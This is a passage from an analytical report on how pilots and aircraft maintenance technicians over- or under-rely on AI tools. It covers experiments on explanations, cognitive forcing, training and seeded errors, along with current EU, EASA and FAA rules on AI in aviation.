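Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much as in the checking rule given earlier, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do alone. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and relied on the AI too much. A bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance. People gave up some of their pay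 for help on a harder task or for clearer explanations.

The two findings are compatible because only some explanations make an answer easier to check. A paragraph about why Brazil has most of South America's people is easy to read but no easier to check than the answer alone. If the explanation is "This procedure covers serial numbers 1201 to 1350, and yours is 1287", the user can check it against the manual in seconds.

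People can also catch a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One said that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. This result is less secure than the others because the contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions. They were also easy to spot in a short paragraph, whereas two incompatible torque values ten steps apart in a procedure would be harder to notice.

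Whether an explanation is worth adding depends on the stakes. Adding one to answers that already had links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If a tool is right 980 times in 1,000 and users behave the same way, the explanation would lead them to accept about 64 more right answers and 1.7 more wrong ones. It would do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 37 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could well be true for flight controls, but probably not for a warranty form.

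Pilots may be more interested in what an app's figures include than in why it made a recommendation. In the diversion study, 17 pilots wanted to know exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, while only three asked why the app recommended an airport. What a figure covers is easy to state on the screen, and users can then see what they still have to check.

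### Alerts and prompts compared with chat

Unlike a chat assistant, an alert can reach people who don't know they need to ask, as the short warnings did in the MIT simulator study. Sound is especially useful in a cockpit because it can interrupt someone who is looking elsewhere without giving them more to read.

But alerts can also take up too much of a crew's attention. Mosier and colleagues describe Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that suffered an engine failure after leaving Singapore in November 2010. Debris damaged many systems, and for more than 90 minutes the crew worked through a long series of alerts, some of which prompted them to repeat earlier actions. The alerting system could report each fault but not identify which mattered most, and the crew made progress when they set the list aside and worked out what was still functioning.

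Timing the prompts to suit the pilot might reduce the burden. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates a pilot's mental workload from blood oxygen in the front of the brain. A language model then selects the form of the prompt (a hand pointing at the right switch, a spoken instruction or text) and its level of detail.

Eight licensed pilots tested the adaptive prompts in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter cockpit. Each worked through a nine-part preflight checklist under three conditions: with the adaptive prompts, with prompts of a random type, and with only the paper checklist and an alarm for mistakes. Prompts appeared when the pilot had not completed a correct action for ten seconds.

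The study reports that pilots' error rate was about 36% lower with the paper checklist alone than with adaptive prompts, which did no better than random ones. Its summary reports shorter completion times with the adaptive system, but the difference was not statistically significant. The workload measure improved for working memory, but that matters little if the pilot sets a switch wrongly.

Pilots made fewer errors with the paper checklist, perhaps because they had to keep checking things themselves. Wen and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have made pilots complacent, while the paper checklist required concentration. One pilot complained about the paper checklist, "I had to constantly check things myself, which slowed me down."

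The evidence is weak, since only one of the eight participants flew Black Hawks and half had never used virtual reality. It still gives airlines that want staff to keep checking a reason to be more cautious about prompts that supply the next step than about warnings that something is wrong. A warning gives the pilot information they lack, while a next-step prompt replaces reading the checklist.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

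A tool can withhold its answer until the user has given their own, which makes any disagreement easier to notice. Psychologists call designs like this "cognitive forcing". Other versions make the user wait before the answer appears.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, though technicians who dislike it may need the help most.

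According to Zhang and colleagues, nearly all research of this kind has tested lay people on simple, artificial tasks. Their own study provides weak evidence that the principle also holds for professionals. Of the eight pilots who had only recommendations in the Hamburg scenario, three ignored them and thought the problem through themselves. Two of those three considered the traffic at Hanover, and none of the other five did. But the pilots chose how to use the app, so the three may simply have been more careful.

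Some of the pilots proposed the same design themselves. One captain compared it to working with a first officer, who will probably agree with him if he names his preferred airport first. He therefore waits for the first officer to speak before giving his own view.

The method needs adapting for lookups, because a technician who doesn't know a torque value can't give one. The tool could ask for something the technician knows, such as the aircraft's serial number, the component or the kind of job, and compare it with the page it found. This could catch a page for the wrong component or aircraft, but not a wrong number taken from the correct page.

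The user also gets no help while forming the first judgement, which is when a tired pilot might need it most. Continuous support was meant to avoid this by giving pilots information while they thought. It worked best in the heart-attack scenario, where pilots could use a plan they had made during normal flight. After the engine failure, they had to deal with the engine for several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved and much of their preparation was out of date.

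### Whether required clicks become routine

An airline could require staff to confirm each answer before using it, but people might soon start clicking without looking. The experiments were too short to test this, because a habit of clicking through a screen would take longer to form than any of the sessions lasted. Kim's participants typically finished in about 15 minutes, the diversion and augmented-reality sessions lasted around 90 minutes, and the Black Hawk sessions lasted about two hours.

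The objection is still plausible. Wen and colleagues chose a preflight checklist for their experiment partly because repetition and complacency make pilots prone to mistakes on it. A box labelled "I have checked the manual" is even more vulnerable, since a person can tick it without opening the manual.

A checking step should be harder to rush if it requires information from the source. A tool could hide its torque value until the technician had entered the value from the manual, then show whether the two agree. This takes more effort than ticking a box, but the technician has to find the number, and the tool shows any disagreement, so nobody has to spot it. For a single number, however, the technician has then done the whole lookup by hand. The tool has only helped by finding the page, which is much the same as what Jo's tool does.

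The frequency of checks probably matters as well. A 15-second check on each of a technician's 40 lookups in a shift would add ten minutes. Requiring it only for the four lookups that involve brakes or flight controls would reduce this to one minute, and the request would be unusual enough to stand out. Staff would also have less reason to look for a way around it, as technicians in Chaparro and colleagues' survey did when procedures were confusing. The tool would have to identify those four lookups reliably, which is easier if it sorts lookups by manual chapter than if it relies on its own confidence.

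An airline could watch for the habit by recording how long the manual page stays open before each confirmation. If the typical time falls from 20 seconds to two over several months, the click has become routine. A steady 20 seconds would be less conclusive about whether people are checking, because the volunteers in the augmented-reality experiment looked at the correct page for minutes and many still followed the wrong instruction.

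## Crew procedures, training, monitoring and rules

If one person's check becomes routine, an airline can add a second person. Airliners already carry two pilots, and maintenance organisations have someone else inspect the most critical work. A second person helps only by noticing errors the first missed, which happens less often when both read the same AI answer.

Suppose a tool gives 20 wrong answers, and each of two readers would miss 40% of them alone. If they miss errors independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so about three of the 20 get through. But readers of the same answer tend to miss the same errors. If the tool has left out a caution, neither reader has anything on the screen to notice. When m is the share that each misses alone and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

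m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 28%, or between five and six of the 20. With a correlation of 1, the second reader catches nothing the first missed, and eight get through.

A second person's check is more independent if they start from the question instead of the answer. They can find the task in the manual themselves and only then compare results. Asking the same tool again would not be an independent check, because it would search the same stored copy with the same gaps. A full second lookup takes time, so it suits work on brakes and flight controls better than warranty forms. In a cockpit, one pilot could read the value aloud from the handbook while the other compares it with the tool's answer.

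### Crews against individuals

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people using an automated aid make fewer errors than one. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

In the experiment described in Skitka's report to NASA, 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. They did the same joystick, gauge and map tasks as in the experiment with and without an aid, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped to monitor the screen while multiplying two-digit numbers, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

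Overall, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If the two members of a pair had checked independently, individuals would have missed about 2.6 events and pairs about 2.6 × 2.6 / 6, or 1.1. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a smaller benefit, such as pairs missing half an event fewer.

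One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as they did alone. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic and could act only by speaking up, which airline pilots, unlike students, train to do.

NASA ran a similar experiment with two-pilot crews and still found automation bias. The experiment included no pilots working alone, so it cannot show how much the second pilot helped.

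### Instructions, prompts and briefings

The student experiment also compared three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, while the second learned that they had to check it. The third group received the same instruction as the second, plus a briefing on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
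|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, plus the briefing | 2.59 |

Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which made no difference. Nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors.

Skitka concludes that the briefing worked better than either of the other kinds of training. The comparison with "could check" is more convincing than the one with "must check", because with about 32 sessions per group, a gap at least as large as the one between the briefing and "must check" would occur by chance about 14% of the time. An airline that writes "staff must verify all AI answers" into its procedures is using the "must check" instruction, which was not reliably better than "could check".

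Students who had the briefing still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. This experiment is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the briefing did reduce one kind of error.

### Letting trainees see the tool fail

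Trainees can also experience failures instead of hearing about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could call up the readings needed to check its advice.

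The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it handled all ten faults correctly for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenters told these students afterwards how well they had detected faults. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

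When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80% of the students who had only received the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group had therefore learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had learned from training. Training lets students experience their first failure of the aid where it can do no harm.

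For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. The two groups did equally badly. Students who had seen the aid miss faults had learned to watch for misses, but not to doubt its diagnoses.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Training for a retrieval assistant should therefore include each kind of error the tool makes, such as missing cautions, superseded pages, procedures for the wrong aircraft and invented steps. A technician who has only seen the tool fail by returning "nothing found" may be no better at checking whether a procedure applies to the aircraft.

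More checking does not prevent every error. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading needed to disprove it. They may have needed to know the system better, or to practise comparing the readings with the diagnosis.

The groups were also very small. The 80% and 18% appear to be eight of ten students and two of eleven. The students took the test on the same day as the training, whereas a technician might go months before meeting a serious error. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. They found that experiencing failures affected people more than how long they had worked with the aid. That is encouraging for training, but it can also lead to disuse, so trainers should include plenty of correct answers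 and watch for trainees who start rejecting them.

### Logging the sources people open

An operator can find out whether training has changed anything by measuring what people check at work. The simplest method is to log when they open the source. Bahner and colleagues used a more precise measure, based on the readings a person needed in order to check each diagnosis:

verification score = relevant items opened / all relevant items

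Checking was scored from 0, for none, to 1, for looking at everything the person needed. Students averaged about 0.6 on the nine faults that the aid handled correctly. Those who later caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had averaged 0.89, while those who accepted it had averaged 0.49.

For a brake valve, the relevant items might be the task page, the list of serial numbers, the cautions and the revision record. A technician who opened three of the four would score 0.75. Someone who knows the manual has to draw up the list for each kind of task. This is a lot of work, but an airline could start with the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

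The log can both undercount and overcount verification. It misses checks that a technician makes on a paper copy or a colleague's tablet. It also records full verification for someone who opens every page without comparing anything, as some of Bahner's students may have done.

### Seeded errors

Operators can use seeded errors to test whether people notice mistakes, which can't be determined from a log. The operator plants known wrong answers under safe conditions and counts how many of them users catch. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

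Suppose an airline plants 60 errors and staff catch them all. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when m is 0.049, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 5%. When staff catch all n errors, this limit is roughly 3/n, which is also 5% for 60 errors.

| Errors planted | Errors missed | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
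|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and staff make 100,000 lookups a year, missing 5% of the errors would let 100 wrong answers through. Staff could have that miss rate even if they caught all 60 seeded errors in a test.

The top row matters because the 60 errors will probably be of several kinds. If only 15 were omitted cautions, staff could catch all 15 and still miss 18% of omitted cautions in service. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Most technicians would notice a torque value ten times too high, so a much better test is to replace a brake valve task with one for the brake shuttle valve.

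Planting errors makes errors more frequent, so the measured miss rate may be lower than it would be without the programme. But if the planted errors keep people alert, that is a benefit for as long as the programme continues.

Planting errors is dangerous because someone may act on one. The tool could reveal the error as soon as the user accepts it, but by then the user may have read the value to a colleague or written it in the log. The tablet could also lose its connection before the correction appears. Operators should not plant errors in flight or during work on an aircraft that will fly. They should do so only in simulators and training hangars, even though people who know they are in training probably check more carefully.

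Staff may also lose trust in the tool or in their employer. A technician who knows that some answers are deliberately false might stop using a useful tool, or might not report a real error because they assume it is another test. An airline can reduce these problems by announcing the programme, revealing each planted error promptly and reporting results only for groups. If managers use the results to discipline people, staff will have good reason to avoid the tool.

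An airline can audit real answers instead of planting errors. An expert checks a random sample of past answers against the manual, then looks in the logs and work records to see what users did with the wrong ones. But if the tool is wrong 2% of the time, finding 60 errors means checking about 3,000 answers, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. The expert may also find that somebody acted on a wrong answer, in which case the airline has to inspect the aircraft.

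### Counting rejected right answers

A technician could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything the tool produces. An operator therefore needs two rates:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers shown

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers shown

In this made-up example, two maintenance stations each see 60 wrong answers and 400 right ones in training.

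| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Station A | 3 of 60 (5%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Station B | 0 of 60 (0%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

Station B's staff caught three more errors than station A's, but they also rejected 112 more right answers. At 6 minutes for each manual search, checking those answers takes more than 11 extra hours, or nearly 4 hours for each additional error caught. That time may be worthwhile for flight controls, but an airline that counts only caught errors would overlook it. The difference in errors could also be luck, since a gap of three to zero in B's favour would occur about 12% of the time if the stations were equally good.

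A technician who checks a correct torque value from the tool against the manual and then uses the value has relied on the tool appropriately, so opening the source does not count as rejecting the answer.

Trust questionnaires are easier to run than behavioural tests, but they do not measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from what people did. Only two used people with relevant expertise, and the other 20 used novices. Of the attempts to improve reliance, seven had a positive effect, five had a negative effect and six had no clear effect. An airline should therefore test a new display or training course on its own staff before assuming it will help.

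In most of these studies, people answered before they saw the AI's advice, which is rarely possible when someone is looking up information. It is still possible to measure whether people were right to accept or reject the tool's answer, as long as somebody knows which answers were correct.

### Maintenance-data duties already in force

Current rules restrict what a technician may do with an AI answer. In the US, section 43.13 of the federal aviation regulations requires people who maintain aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or instructions, or other methods that the FAA accepts. Repair stations must also keep their maintenance data current and accessible during the work.

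The EU's Part-145 rules require maintenance organisations to hold and use the applicable current maintenance data. Their work cards must either copy the data accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual. An AI paraphrase on a work card would probably satisfy neither condition, but a link to the exact task should satisfy the second. Planting a false procedure in live work would probably also break the rules.

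These duties cover the data a technician works from, but not how the technician finds it. A tool that opens the right page of the current manual is easily compatible with them. A tool that writes its own steps is also compatible if the technician then works from the manual, but the rules do not ensure that this happens.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) required the agency's own employees and contractors to review all generative AI output for validity, accuracy and completeness, and barred them from citing it as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The notice did not apply to airlines or repair stations, and it was due to lapse on March 23, 2026. It is useful mainly as an example of a regulator relying on human review without requiring anyone to measure how well the reviewers did.

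### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is in force, but most of its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

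The Act treats aviation separately, obliging the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the EU's civil aviation regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes how the amending law extended this duty to more of the Commission's aviation powers while leaving aviation's existing authorities in charge. The details for airlines therefore depend on aviation rules that are still being prepared.

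The Act probably does not ban language models from safety-critical work, although some people in aviation believe it already does. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, says they are banned because of hallucinations. However, the Act's high-risk requirements depend on what a system is for and do not exclude a particular kind of model. EASA also plans for language models in its own work on AI.

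### EASA's levels and where retrieval falls

EASA classifies aviation AI by how it divides work between the person and the system. A 2026 paper that EASA presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Example from lookup work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, without direct interaction with a user or a link to a decision | Sorting new manual pages overnight |
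| 1 | Helps a person acquire information, analyse it or decide | Finding a brake task for a technician |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight | Choosing the task and ordering the part |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | None among current retrieval assistants |

The examples are illustrative and do not come from EASA. On this scale, nearly all retrieval assistants are at Level 1. EASA's more detailed guidance divides Level 1 into 1A and 1B, which the EUROCONTROL paper describes as machine-learning support and a "cognitive assistant". A ranked list of pages seems closer to 1A, and a tool that recommends a procedure closer to 1B.

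An AI tool's level describes who does the work, so an operator still has to assess what harm a wrong answer could do. For example, a Level 1 tool that gives the wrong torque value for a flight control could do more harm than a Level 2 tool that orders the wrong cabin light.

### NPA 2025-07 and the guidance around it

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that it covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems and includes AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The group that helped develop it included the FAA, Amazon, Boeing and Thales.

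The proposal is not in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is also needed to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). Neither the responses nor the second proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

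It is unclear how much of a RAG assistant the first proposal covers. Halldale says it covers data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives language models as an example of "hybrid AI", a separate category that combines machine learning with methods based on logic or stored knowledge. The presentation also lists work on trustworthy AI tools separately from the rulemaking. A troubleshooting assistant in a hangar could end up under that work, since it is not part of the aircraft.

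EASA's concept papers explain its thinking in more detail but are not binding. EASA states in the second issue, from March 2024, that the paper is not definitive guidance. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue that adds more AI techniques and Level 3 systems, and took comments until August 12. Developers can use these papers to anticipate what EASA may ask for, but cannot treat them as approval.

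### The pilots' position

Two pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), call for stricter limits in their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They want AI to offer pilots options, never a fixed outcome, and to explain how it selected those options and how confident it is. They also want regulators to hold AI, including AI used in maintenance, to the same standard as other aviation systems. They consider "black box" systems unsuitable for these uses.

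The demand for options makes more sense when a pilot has to choose an airport than when someone looks up a torque value or a flap setting, where only one answer is right and any alternatives would be wrong. For those lookups, the equivalent would be a list of pages, so that the user can choose one and read the source.

A strict ban on black boxes could exclude every tool that uses a language model, because nobody can fully trace how such a model produces its output. This seems too strict for a tool that only ranks pages. The user can judge a page without knowing why the model ranked it first, although they still cannot tell what the model left out.

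The pilot associations ECA and IFALPA argue that trust should come from transparency, certification and training, and they object to building trust as a branding exercise. They want operators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a person saw at any time. For a retrieval assistant, that means storing the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and the manual revision. Airlines need the same record to audit real errors, so keeping it would help operators as well as pilots.

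The unions' position on data complicates the monitoring. They accept the use of professionals' data for AI only with collective consent, legal safeguards and protection from misuse, and they want compensation for any commercial value. A log of which pilots open the source is data of this kind. The unions have an interest in protecting their members, but the safety argument is also sound, because people who fear punishment will find ways to make the log look good. An airline would do well to agree with staff beforehand on who can see individual results and how long it will keep them.

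### When human checks replace tool qualification

In the 2026 paper, EASA also suggests that a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough for its job) if people fully and independently verify its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This position is important for retrieval assistants, but it is not a rule either, because the paper is a contribution to international discussion.

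The argument for proportionate requirements is that regulators and operators should spend the most effort where people rely on a tool most. Putting a search box that opens manual pages through the same process as a system that flies the aircraft would waste effort. Heavy requirements could also keep a useful tool from small operators, whose staff would continue to search poorly without it.

Having staff check answers also reduces the testing needed to show that errors are rare enough. Suppose an operator will accept staff acting on one wrong answer in every 10,000 lookups. Under the 3/n rule, the operator would need about 30,000 test lookups with no errors to show that the tool alone meets this target. If staff catch at least 95% of errors, the tool can be wrong in one lookup in 500 and still meet it. The operator could support those two figures with about 60 seeded errors, all caught, and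 1,500 test lookups with no errors, provided the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the tool's own.

This only works if someone measures the checking. In Skitka's experiment, an order to check and a prompt on every instruction did not reliably reduce commission errors. Most of the students in Bahner's study accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning that the aid could fail. None of the participants were licensed staff, who may well do better, but an operator that wants the exemption should have to show that its staff do. EASA's own paper warns that people may trust AI too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. That warning is hard to reconcile with accepting a written procedure as proof of verification.

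The operator also has to know how often the tool is wrong, because a check that is good enough for an accurate tool can be far too weak for a poor one. If the tool is wrong in 2% of lookups, staff have to catch 99.5% of its errors to meet the same target. To show that they can, they would have to catch every error in a test with about 600 seeded errors.

Verifying the output "fully" is the harder condition to meet for tools that filter or summarise. A technician can fully verify a torque value by reading one page, but a dispatcher has to read all 27 pages of notices to verify that a summary has left out nothing important, so the tool saves no time. An airline that buys such a tool to save reading time probably does not intend its dispatchers to read every page. Under EASA's position, the tool should then need qualification, even if the airline's manual requires dispatchers to check every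 summary.
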